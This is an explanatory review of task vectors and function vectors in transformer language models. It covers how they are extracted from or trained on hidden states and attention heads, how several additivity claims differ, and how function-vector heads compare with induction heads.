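# Task vectors in transformer language models: how they are extracted from hidden states, and whether task information adds up separately over long contexts

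## What is a task vector, and in what senses could it be additive?

A task vector is a direction in a language model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text) that encodes which task a prompt demonstrates. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", which a capable model continues with "slow". The prompt doesn't include the rule, so the model has to infer from two pairs of words that the right-hand word is the opposite of the left-hand one, and not just some other common adjective, and then apply that rule to "fast".

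In 2023, two groups of researchers reported that a model's hidden states represent the task it infers from demonstrations in a form compact enough to copy. They took a vector from a run with demonstrations and inserted it into a run on an input without any, such as "fast →", and the model often still performed the task. Other researchers have since described task vectors as sums of simpler parts, but they have meant at least three different things by this, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

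### From a prompt to a prediction

In-context learning is the ability of a model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each worked pair, such as "hot → cold", is a demonstration, and the final input, such as "fast", is the query. An n-shot prompt holds n demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt holds only the query and the arrow after it. Because the weights stay fixed, any information about the task that the model takes from the prompt must be in the temporary quantities it computes, which is why researchers look for it in the hidden states.

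A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The hidden state at a given token and layer is the vector that the model holds there after that layer has done its work. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at one token as a running sum:

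hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + output of the layer's MLP + outputs of its attention heads

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last arrow assigns a weight to each earlier token and brings over a weighted mix of the information at those positions. So anything the last arrow's hidden state contains about "hot → cold" came through attention. After the final layer, a linear map turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the prediction.

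Although the hidden state is a running sum, task information need not be a separate term in it. Each head or MLP adds a nonlinear function of its layer's input, so its contribution can depend on the task and the current word jointly, in a way that separate task and word terms would not capture.

### What a task vector does

Researchers define a task vector in practice through an intervention called injection. They store a vector from one run of the model, insert it into the hidden states of another run, and observe how the output changes. The vector can either replace the hidden state at the chosen position or be added to it. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes this task-vector mode from the familiar zero-shot and in-context modes. In zero-shot mode the model receives only the query, while in in-context mode it also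 receives demonstrations. In task-vector mode it receives the query and a vector computed from the demonstrations, but not the demonstrations themselves.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt with demonstrations and used it to replace the hidden state at the arrow of a prompt that contained only a new query. With this vector, models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept around 80 to 90% of their ordinary few-shot accuracy across 18 simple tasks (translation, grammar, factual recall, operations on letters and lists). Without it, they reached only 10 to 20%.

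They also tested injected vectors that conflicted with the prompt. When the demonstrations returned the last item of a list, but the injected vector came from prompts about returning the first, the model returned the first item 78% of the time. The model followed the injected vector more often than the demonstrations in all three task pairs they report for this test, though I would not read too much into so few pairs.

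Todd and colleagues arrived at the idea independently and used addition. Their function vector is not a whole hidden state but the sum of the average outputs of a small set of attention heads (ten in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). On zero-shot prompts for six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector carries. GPT-J's vector lacks a good part of that ability.

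Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than performing the task itself. Consistent with this, the vector's effect drops sharply when they add it in the late layers, where little computation remains. Antonyms show why adding a fixed offset d to a word's vector can't always be enough to perform a task. If hot + d gave cold and cold + d gave hot, d would have to be zero.

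Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, count a task vector as formed when injecting it raises accuracy above the zero-shot level and close to the few-shot level. "Close" is a matter of degree, and in the small transformers they trained from scratch, the task encoding was often weak or spread over several places.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) had already used "task vector" to mean a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding this vector changes the model for every prompt. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the term for hidden states. Whether weight differences add up is a separate question, and Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) found in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* that the answer depends on the prompts used to test the merged model.

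### Three claims of additivity

The separation claim concerns a single hidden state. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, propose that once the context is long enough,

h(t) ≈ μ(t) + θ(task) + ν(token)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at position t in some layer, μ(t) is the average hidden state at that position over all tasks, and ν depends only on the token at position t. The task vector θ is the average of h(t) over sequences from one task, minus μ(t), in the limit as the context length goes to infinity.

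Additivity means that the task part θ does not depend on the token and the token part ν does not depend on the task. One of the paper's experiments uses loaded dice, where the task is which die produced the sequence and the tokens are the faces rolled. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one entry of the hidden state averages 1 after die A shows a three, 4 after die A shows a six, and 3 after die B shows a three. Switching from die A to die B adds 2 when the face is a three, so under additivity it must also add 2 when the face is a six, giving an average of 6. If the average is 9 instead, no sum of a die part and a face part can reproduce all four averages, and the part that the sum cannot reproduce is the interaction between task and token.

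The demonstration claim concerns how a prompt's task vector comes about. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, propose that for an n-shot prompt

v(prompt) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The left side is the function vector of the whole prompt. Each vᵢ is the vector for one example, computed by blocking attention so that the final position can attend only to demonstration i and the query. If the formula holds, the antonym vector for the opening prompt is roughly a weighted sum of what "hot → cold" and "big → small" each contribute alone. Wang and colleagues fit the weights once across a whole batch of prompts. Each weight therefore depends on a demonstration's position in the prompt, not on its word pair, which makes the formula much less likely to fit by accident.

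The composition claim concerns different tasks:

v(A combined with B) ≈ v(A) + v(B)

Todd and colleagues tested a version of it on lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the combined task is to name the capital of the last country, Paris. They had no vector for "last" alone or for "capital" alone, since a prompt has to demonstrate a complete task. But if each complete task is a sum of a selection part and a transformation part, the unwanted parts cancel:

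(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

In one experiment, researchers tried to build a vector for "name the capital of the last item". They added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "name the capital of the first item", subtracted the vector for "copy the first item", and injected the result into the model. This method worked for some combinations of tasks and failed for others.

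These claims are about different kinds of vectors. Yan and colleagues use whole hidden states with their average subtracted, mostly from small transformers that they trained for the purpose. The demonstration and composition claims are about function vectors in pretrained language models, and of these two, only the composition claim is about vectors averaged over many prompts.

### Why none of the claims implies another

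The separation claim can hold while the demonstration claim fails. Suppose the demonstrations are "2 → 4" and "3 → 6". Alone, "2 → 4" fits doubling, squaring and adding two, while "3 → 6" fits doubling and adding three. Only doubling fits both, so the pairs together identify the task by elimination. After reading them, a model could hold a clean doubling vector plus a clean token part, as the separation claim requires. But if each pair alone produces a blend of the tasks it fits, and the vectors for these tasks point in independent directions, no weighted sum of the two blends equals the doubling vector, because each blend contains vectors for other tasks that the other blend cannot cancel.

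The demonstration claim can hold even if separation fails. It compares vectors within one prompt, and the final position can attend to the query when each vector is computed. Changing the query from "fast" to another word might therefore shift all the per-example vectors together with the full prompt's vector. The sum would still hold for each query, but the task part would depend on the query.

Vectors for different tasks could compose even if both other kinds of additivity fail. Averaging over many prompts removes much of what is specific to each query, so the averaged vectors could add neatly even if individual hidden states contain a large interaction between task and query. The vectors could also sum even if each prompt's task vector appears all at once, at the demonstration that rules out the last alternative.

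The other two claims don't imply composition either. Demonstrations of "name the capital of the last country" could add up perfectly to that task's vector even if it were unrelated to the vector for "copy the last item". Todd and colleagues found tasks that the model performed well, both from demonstrations and from the task's own function vector, but for which composition worked poorly.

The dice example makes the difference between separation and composition clearer. Yan and colleagues subtract the average over tasks, so their task vectors sum to zero. With only two dice, each vector is the negative of the other, and adding them gives zero, which represents no particular die. Choosing a different reference point would avoid this cancellation, but in their account a position between two task vectors would still represent uncertainty about which die is in use. Composition requires the sum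 to represent both tasks at once.

### What counts as a long context

The separation claim is about a limit that depends more on how clearly the context identifies the task than on how many tokens it contains. The posterior measures this by giving the probability of each candidate task given the context so far. Yan and colleagues show that separation follows if the hidden state mixes the task vectors in proportion to the posterior and the posterior concentrates on the true task.

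How soon that happens depends on how similar the candidates are. Suppose a model has to tell a loaded die from a fair one, with both equally likely at the outset. If the loaded die shows a six half the time and the other faces equally often, each of its rolls raises the natural logarithm of the odds in its favor by about 0.29 on average. Odds of 99 to 1 have a logarithm of about 4.6, so reaching them takes roughly 16 rolls. If the die shows a six only a quarter of the time, the average increase is about 0.022, and reaching the same odds takes around 200 rolls. With one roll per token, a context of 100 tokens is usually long enough to reach those odds for the first loaded die but not for the second.

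Yan and colleagues train transformers of 6 or 16 layers from scratch. Their contexts run to 128 tokens for dice and linear regression, and to 192 for Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends on the one before) and a language of nested brackets. They estimate a task vector by averaging over a window of about 15 to 30 positions late in the sequence, where the posterior has largely settled. A ten-shot prompt of single-word antonyms is shorter, at about 40 tokens if each word is one token, and its task may be clear within the first few pairs. All of these contexts are far shorter than the many thousands of tokens that "long context" usually suggests for commercial language models.

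## How is a task vector extracted from hidden states?

A model predicts the answer to "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" from the hidden state at the last arrow, so that is the natural place to look for a task vector. But attention heads at the arrow can bring in information about "fast" at every layer, and by the final layer the hidden state must give "slow" a higher probability than any other word. A researcher who copies the state may therefore copy the answer instead of the task. To avoid this, Hendel and colleagues changed the query, while Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts and kept only the outputs of certain attention heads. Papers from 2026 still build on both methods.

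### Copying a whole hidden state

In principle, a model could answer by finding the demonstration most similar to the query and adapting its output, without ever representing the task. Hendel and colleagues proposed that it does something simpler. Writing S for the demonstrations and x for the query, they suggest that

output = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Here A is a computation in the earlier layers that compresses the demonstrations into a vector θ, and f is a computation in the later layers that applies θ to the query. Testing this meant keeping the query out of A and the demonstrations out of f. An ordinary run does neither, because the last arrow can attend to every earlier token in every layer.

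They therefore split the computation over two runs. For the antonym prompt, the procedure would go like this:

1. Swap the query for a dummy query, say "tall", and run the model on "hot → cold, big → small, tall →".
2. Store the hidden state at the last arrow after some intermediate layer L. This is θ.
3. Run the model on "fast →" alone and, after layer L, replace the hidden state at the arrow with θ.
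4. Let the remaining layers finish and take the model's prediction at the arrow.

The dummy query keeps the answer to the test query out of θ. If θ came from a prompt that ends in "fast →", it might already contain "slow", and the later layers would only have to pass it on. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that θ encodes the task. If the prompt ends in "tall →" instead, any answer that leaks into θ will be "short", so the model has to combine θ with "fast" to produce "slow". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but this led to poor performance. They don't explain why. Perhaps a model that wasn't trained with such a gap computes something odd at the arrow.

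After the replacement in step 3, the later layers can still attend to the query, because "Fast" has its own position in the second run. θ overwrites whatever the model computed at the position after the query, so the token there hardly matters.

The choice of L matters. If L is too early, the hidden state at the arrow presumably doesn't yet encode the task from the demonstrations. If L is too late, the hidden state has already moved toward the answer for "tall", and few layers remain to process "fast". Hendel and colleagues compared layers on held-out data and kept the best. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three of their LLaMA models, even though the models have between 32 and 60 layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who average the hidden states at the arrows over several prompts, also found the strongest effects in the middle layers of Gemma 1 2B and chose layer 12.

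On average, the vector preserved most of the few-shot accuracy in all seven models that Hendel and colleagues tested (three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J), but the individual tasks varied a good deal. These are some of the accuracies for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA:

| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Demonstrations in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
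| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Replacing the demonstrations with the vector lowers accuracy only slightly for antonyms and raises it for the next-letter task. Accuracy drops more for translation; in the smallest Pythia model, it was 0.26 with the English-to-Spanish vector and 0.76 with demonstrations. For some tasks the vector can add almost nothing, because the model already does well without demonstrations. The largest LLaMA, for example, returned the first item of a list 96% of the time without any. All 18 tasks have single-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues leave open whether one vector would be enough for harder problems such as arithmetic reasoning.

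### What the copied state contains

These accuracies show that θ is often sufficient when the model has no other information about the task, but not that the model relies on such a summary when the demonstrations are also in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues addressed this with their conflicting-task test, in which the demonstrations show task A but the injected vector comes from task B.

When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the injected vector was for turning them into gerunds, the model produced the correct gerund 95% of the time. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalizing letters, the model capitalized the letter 77% of the time, close to the 78% for the two list tasks. Without the injection, the model did the demonstrated task, task A, with 92 to 96% accuracy. The later layers could still attend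 to the demonstrations after the injection, but they seem mostly not to have used them.

This is good evidence that the arrow's hidden state at layer L controls the task, but the test covers few task pairs and has other limits. The injection overwrites any information about task A in that state, so the test measures whether later layers use the demonstrations again. It can't show how the model would behave if vectors for A and B were both present. Hendel and colleagues also report only the accuracy on task B, so it is unclear whether the remaining answers followed the demonstrations or were wrong for both tasks.

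If θ encodes the task, it should change little when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. One test of this used 50 vectors per task from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, each extracted with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, and in a two-dimensional plot each task formed its own cluster. Clustering is a weaker property than additive separability, because clusters form whenever differences between tasks are larger than differences between dummy queries. A hidden state can meet that condition and still contain a sizable interaction between task and query.

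Hendel and colleagues also applied the model's final linear map directly to θ, skipping the layers in between, to see which tokens scored highest. For French to English in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the top 20 tokens include "English" and "translate". For the previous-letter task, they include "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words occurred in the prompts. The results are much harder to interpret in other models. The French-to-English vector in the largest Pythia model gives "in", "and", "m" and "d", and GPT-J's gerund vector gives "getting", "storing" and "working", which are examples of the task's outputs rather than descriptions of the task.

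### Selecting and summing attention heads

In a simpler first experiment, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to the hidden state of a zero-shot run. Because each prompt ends in a different query, averaging dilutes the information specific to any one query, much as the dummy query keeps the real answer out of θ. Adding the average at layer 12 made GPT-J produce antonyms 24.3% of the time. The method did much worse on other tasks, and over six tasks it raised zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%.

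One plausible reason is that a whole hidden state also encodes information unrelated to the task, including the position and the prompt format, and adding it to another hidden state counts this information twice. Hendel and colleagues avoided this by replacing the state instead of adding to it. Todd and colleagues wanted only the part that comes from the demonstrations, so they looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the last token.

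First they compute what each head normally contributes during a task. For head j in layer ℓ, the average output for task t is

ā(ℓ, j, t) = average over prompts p for task t of a(ℓ, j, p)

where a(ℓ, j, p) is the vector that the head adds to the hidden state at the last token of prompt p. They use 100 ten-shot prompts per task and include only prompts that the model answers correctly.

Then they break the demonstrations. They shuffle the outputs among the inputs, so that the antonym prompt might become "hot → small, big → cold, fast →". The format and the words stay the same, but the pairs no longer demonstrate opposites, and the model becomes less likely to answer "slow". (Their actual prompts have ten pairs, so the shuffling is more thorough than it can be with two.)

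Finally, they run the model on the shuffled prompt again, replace the output of one head with its average from intact antonym prompts, and measure how much this helps:

effect of the head = P("slow" | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P("slow" | shuffled prompt)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that "slow" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.15 after the replacement. The head's effect on this prompt is then 0.05. Todd and colleagues average the effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. Most of GPT-J's 448 heads have little effect, and even the strongest raises the probability of the correct answer by only about 0.053 on average. The ten strongest heads form a set that they call 𝒜, and the function vector for task t is

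v(t) = sum of ā(ℓ, j, t) over all heads in 𝒜

The same attention heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. For example, GPT-J's function vectors for antonyms and for capitals are both sums of the average outputs of the same ten heads. Todd and colleagues chose more heads for bigger models, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the last token of "fast →", about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The heads in 𝒜 come from several layers, so the method moves some of their outputs to a layer where they would not normally occur. They justify this by noting that nearby layers add to the same running sum, and that earlier researchers swapped adjacent layers with little effect.

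With this vector, GPT-J produced the correct antonym on 48.2% of zero-shot queries, about twice as often as with the averaged hidden state. Hendel and colleagues report 74% for LLaMA, but the models and queries differ, so we can't conclude from these figures that replacing a whole state works better than adding selected heads.

Over the same six tasks, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%, but accuracy on zero-shot prompts reached only 57.5%. A shuffled prompt already shows the model the format and the kind of word to produce. The vector therefore seems to lack this information more than the rule itself.

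The vector also works in text unlike the prompts it came from. Todd and colleagues inserted words into the sentence opening 'The word "x", means' and checked whether the antonym appeared within the next five tokens. It did 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. For "limitless", GPT-J continued with "without limits" normally and "finite" with the vector. Vectors for some other tasks, including synonyms and sentiment classification, had little effect in GPT-J.

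Like Hendel and colleagues, Todd and colleagues applied the final linear map to their vectors, but they also tested whether the words a vector promotes explain its effect. The antonym vector promotes words such as "lesser", "negate" and "destroy", while the vector for capitals promotes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". If a function vector only promoted such words, any other vector that promoted the same words should work equally well. They constructed a different vector that matched the antonym vector's top 100 words almost perfectly, and GPT-J's accuracy with it was 4.8%. Matching the entire vocabulary raised accuracy on antonyms to 39.6%, but accuracy on capitals was only 29.0%, against 83.2% with the real vector. The words that a task vector projects to, including the readable ones from LLaMA, are therefore a poor guide to what it does.

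Ranking heads by how much they help leaves out heads that respond to the task but work against the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports such heads in three Pythia models. It selected heads by their sensitivity to the labels in the demonstrations, and some of these heads opposed the correct prediction. A different selection rule could therefore give a different function vector for the same task.

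Other variants take activations from different places. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* uses state vectors as a baseline. A state vector is the average, over all demonstrations, of the attention activations at the separator after each demonstration's input. Other methods train the vector or derive it from a formula.

### In-context vectors

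Liu and colleagues took a different approach in work they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. Their in-context vector comes from pairs of texts, for instance a rude sentence and a polite version of it. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, describe the method and compare it with function vectors. For each pair i, the model processes the two texts separately, and subtracting the resulting hidden states gives

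dᵢ = h(desired text i) − h(original text i)

The in-context vector is the principal direction of these differences, the single direction that accounts for as much of them as possible. Subtraction largely cancels the content that both texts in a pair share, and the quirks of individual pairs should matter less as more pairs are used. Liu and colleagues add the vector at every layer and every token position, scaled by a strength the user chooses. They don't try to identify which parts of the model produce the differences.

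It is less obvious how to form pairs for antonyms than for rude and polite sentences, because "hot" and "cold" are an input and an output, not two versions of the same text. Brumley and colleagues paired "hot" followed by a few random words with "hot" followed by "cold". The difference contains whatever distinguishes a correct answer from an arbitrary one.

Brumley and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Function vectors did better on all four word-level tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalization), even though they tuned only the in-context vectors, adjusting the strength and the number of pairs. On capitalization, accuracy was 28.8% without a vector, 97.1% with the function vector and 66.5% with the in-context vector. An in-context vector made from pairs in Liu and colleagues' original format gave no benefit, with an accuracy of 25.9%.

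The order was reversed for changes of tone. When the task was to continue a negative review with positive text, 23.8% of continuations were positive without a vector, 15.4% with the function vector and 86.5% with the in-context vector. The in-context vector also made the text much more repetitive. Pairs in the original format kept the text more fluent but changed the tone less.

Brumley and colleagues suggest that a function vector, which sums the outputs of a few attention heads, can capture a task only if a few heads carry it. In their experiments, function vectors worked well for tasks on which the 20 strongest heads had a large total effect, such as capitals, and poorly where that effect was small, as in rewriting toxic sentences. This evidence is only suggestive because they tested one model on a handful of tasks. Adding the function vector to two middle layers instead of one earlier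 layer also improved the results on tone, so where they added the vector may partly explain the poor results.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was a different kind of attention head, the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it as a head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. For example, if "hot → cold" appears in a prompt and "hot" comes up again, the head can help the model produce "cold". Literal copying can't produce "slow" from "fast" if "fast" hasn't appeared before, but the paper argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models.

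Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads and induction heads partly overlap in GPT-J. Only three of the ten heads in the model's function vector also behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 pretrained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens, and measured how strongly the head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The function-vector score is the head's causal effect on shuffled prompts, measured with Todd and colleagues' method. They classified the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads,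 respectively.

In seven of the models no head belonged to both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. A researcher who disables induction heads may therefore also disable heads that carry task information, and wrongly attribute the resulting damage to the loss of induction.

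Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over all tasks, then measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. Disabling either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy, and disabling function-vector heads reduced it more. They then repeated the experiment, leaving the top function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

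Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads for their attention pattern on random tokens, so a comparison based on few-shot answers favors function-vector heads. Using separate tasks for scoring and evaluation reduces this problem, because it shows that the same heads matter for tasks that played no part in choosing them. The gap is also larger than the selection rule alone would suggest, with induction heads no better than random ones.

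Yin and Steinhardt think earlier researchers came to a different conclusion mainly because "in-context learning" had two meanings. The 2022 paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which reflects how it uses a growing context in general. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with size. A model can get better at predicting ordinary text by picking up repeated names and phrases, even when there is no task to infer.

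*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three newly trained models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy, and induction heads mattered more for how much the model gained from a longer context. Beyond the first few tokens, disabling function-vector heads initially does more damage, but this damage soon stops growing, while the damage from disabling induction heads increases as the text goes on. If that holds generally, the longer the context, the more it contributes to predictions other than through the heads researchers use to build function vectors. The two nonstandard models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, so the balance between the two kinds of heads depends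 on architecture and not only on size.

Induction heads may matter more for some few-shot tasks than for others. Copying is more useful in classification than in finding antonyms, because the correct label has usually appeared in the prompt already. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in classification tasks, hidden states for queries with different labels move apart in the early layers, then align with the model's output directions for those labels in later layers. Both induction heads and task vectors contributed to this alignment.

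Function-vector heads may develop out of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head showed the reverse shift. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler copying mechanism of induction heads helps models learn the more abstract mechanism of function-vector heads. However, some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

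*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) suggests what such an abstract mechanism might look like in the pretrained model Gemma 2-2B. It studies rules such as ABA, a kind of induction over placeholders in which the third item must repeat the first, whatever the items are. A function vector built from 29 heads with Todd and colleagues' method, then multiplied by 25, raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same length gave 0.5%. Disabling nine heads that retrieve the required item from the prompt cut accuracy with the function vector to 13%. The vector supplied the rule, but the model still needed other heads to find the right item.

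## Do different ways of estimating a task vector agree?

Hendel and colleagues copied each task vector from a single prompt, so it is only an estimate. Besides the task, it can contain some information about the dummy query, the arrow and the position in the prompt, all of which is error.

Averaging over prompts reduces some of these errors. If the traces of the query vary independently from prompt to prompt, averaging 100 prompts shrinks them about tenfold. The traces of the arrow and the format are much the same in every prompt, so averaging doesn't remove them. Subtracting the average over many tasks, as Yan and colleagues do, removes what the tasks share.

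The choice of layer is another source of error, since researchers usually take the layer where injection works best. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* chose the layer for its comparison of methods using 32 labelled examples per task. If the true accuracy is 70%, a sample of 32 measures it with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a worse layer can easily score higher. Results also depend on which demonstrations are used. When Qwen-3-8B classified questions by the type of answer they ask for, its accuracy with a copied hidden state varied by about 8 points either way over five random draws of demonstrations, compared with about 5 when the demonstrations were in the prompt.

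Choosing the layer by accuracy also means that even a copied vector is partly a product of optimization. Later estimators take this much further, fitting some or all of the vector to the predictions they want. (Three of them go by the abbreviation LTV, for "learnable", "learned" and "linear" task vector, and they are quite different methods.)

### Learned weights for attention heads

A function vector counts the outputs of a few selected heads in full and ignores all the others. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, argue that heads contribute to different degrees, and give every head its own weight. They build a separate vector for each layer ℓ:

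v(ℓ, t) = ω(ℓ, 1) ā(ℓ, 1, t) + … + ω(ℓ, J) ā(ℓ, J, t)

As in Todd and colleagues' method, ā is a head's average output over prompts for task t, and J is the number of heads in the layer. Each vector goes into the layer it came from, so every head's output stays at its normal depth.

Saglam and colleagues learn one weight for each attention head, or 448 weights for GPT-J. They run the model on prompts with shuffled labels and adjust these weights by gradient descent to make the correct answer more likely. Because the labels are shuffled and the model itself doesn't change, the information about the task has to come from the vectors.

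The learned weights had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered 15 language tasks, each tested with no demonstrations and with five. In 19 of them, the lead over every other method was statistically clear. On antonyms without demonstrations, GPT-J scored 2.3% by itself, 29.6% with a copied hidden state, 35.2% with a function vector and 53.5% with the learned weights. The exception was picking out place names without demonstrations, where the function vector reached 37.9% and the learned weights 27.3%.

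Part of the gain could come from supervised training, as the method uses 10,000 examples per task and about 120,000 training steps. Saglam and colleagues address this possibility with small GPT-2 models (9.5 million parameters) trained from scratch to infer a numerical function from examples. For linear functions, training covered prompts of about 40 examples, and the models' errors grew on longer prompts. Learning 96 head weights kept the error low up to about 100 examples. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, brought no notable improvement, although it trained about 196,000 parameters.

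They conclude that the benefit comes from encoding the task and not from fine-tuning. I don't think the experiment settles this, because the long prompts still contain the demonstrations. The learned weights might mostly improve how the model handles unfamiliar positions.

The method was meant to approximate the weights that the model itself uses, but Saglam and colleagues saw no meaningful pattern when they plotted the learned weights. All the weights lay between −3 and 3, but this is uninformative because they were initialized from a standard normal distribution, which already puts 99.7% of values in that range. If the outputs of several heads overlap, many different weightings produce nearly the same sum, and nothing in training favors the model's own.

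### Training the vector itself

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, do without the heads as well. Their vector θ is a free list of numbers, one for each dimension of the hidden state. They add it to the hidden state at the last token of a zero-shot query and use gradient descent to minimize

−log P(correct answer | query, θ)

over a set of training queries. The standard version of the method uses no demonstrations at all. The vector learns the task from labelled queries, which for antonyms means 240 word pairs for training and another 160 for deciding when to stop.

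Across seven tasks in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, injection at the middle layer gave these average accuracies:

| Where the vector goes | Copied hidden state | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the query | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token of the query | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last token of an eight-shot prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The trained vector outperformed the two extracted vectors at every layer, including late ones where extracted vectors barely work. The first row somewhat disadvantages the extracted vectors because their performance depends heavily on the layer, and the middle layer may not be their best. Results for other models were broadly similar.

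With eight demonstrations and no vector, the model scored slightly below 80%. The trained vector therefore does better than the prompt that a task vector is supposed to summarize, so it must contain something that the model doesn't get from eight demonstrations. This makes the vector useful as a tool, but it is evidence against treating the vector as a record of what the model inferred. The result at the fourth token is further evidence against this, because it shows that a model can use a vector at a position where it would probably never have produced one.

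Yang and colleagues trained five vectors per task to see whether training produces the same vector each time. Vectors for the same task pointed in similar directions, and vectors for different tasks mostly didn't. Agreement between vectors for the same task was strong in the Llama 2 models but only moderate in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The vectors for two of the tasks, SNLI and RTE, also resembled each other. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' shared labels, "true" and "false", and infer that a trained vector's direction depends heavily on the words it has to promote. But both tasks also involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so we would also expect similar vectors if they encode the task itself. Training a vector on one of these tasks with new labels would help separate the two explanations.

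### What later layers do with a trained vector

A vector in the middle of the model has to pass through many layers before it affects the prediction. An attention head multiplies each hidden state it reads by two fixed matrices, W_V and W_O, and weights the results by how much attention it pays to each position. Adding θ at the last token therefore adds roughly

c × W_O W_V θ

to the head's output there, where c is the attention the head pays to that token. (This leaves out the normalization before each layer and any change in the attention itself.)

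Yang and colleagues tested whether θ acts mainly through this route. They summed W_O W_V θ over all heads after the injection point, rescaled the sum to the length of θ, and injected it in place of θ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the substitute recovered much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in four other models but failed in the remaining three.

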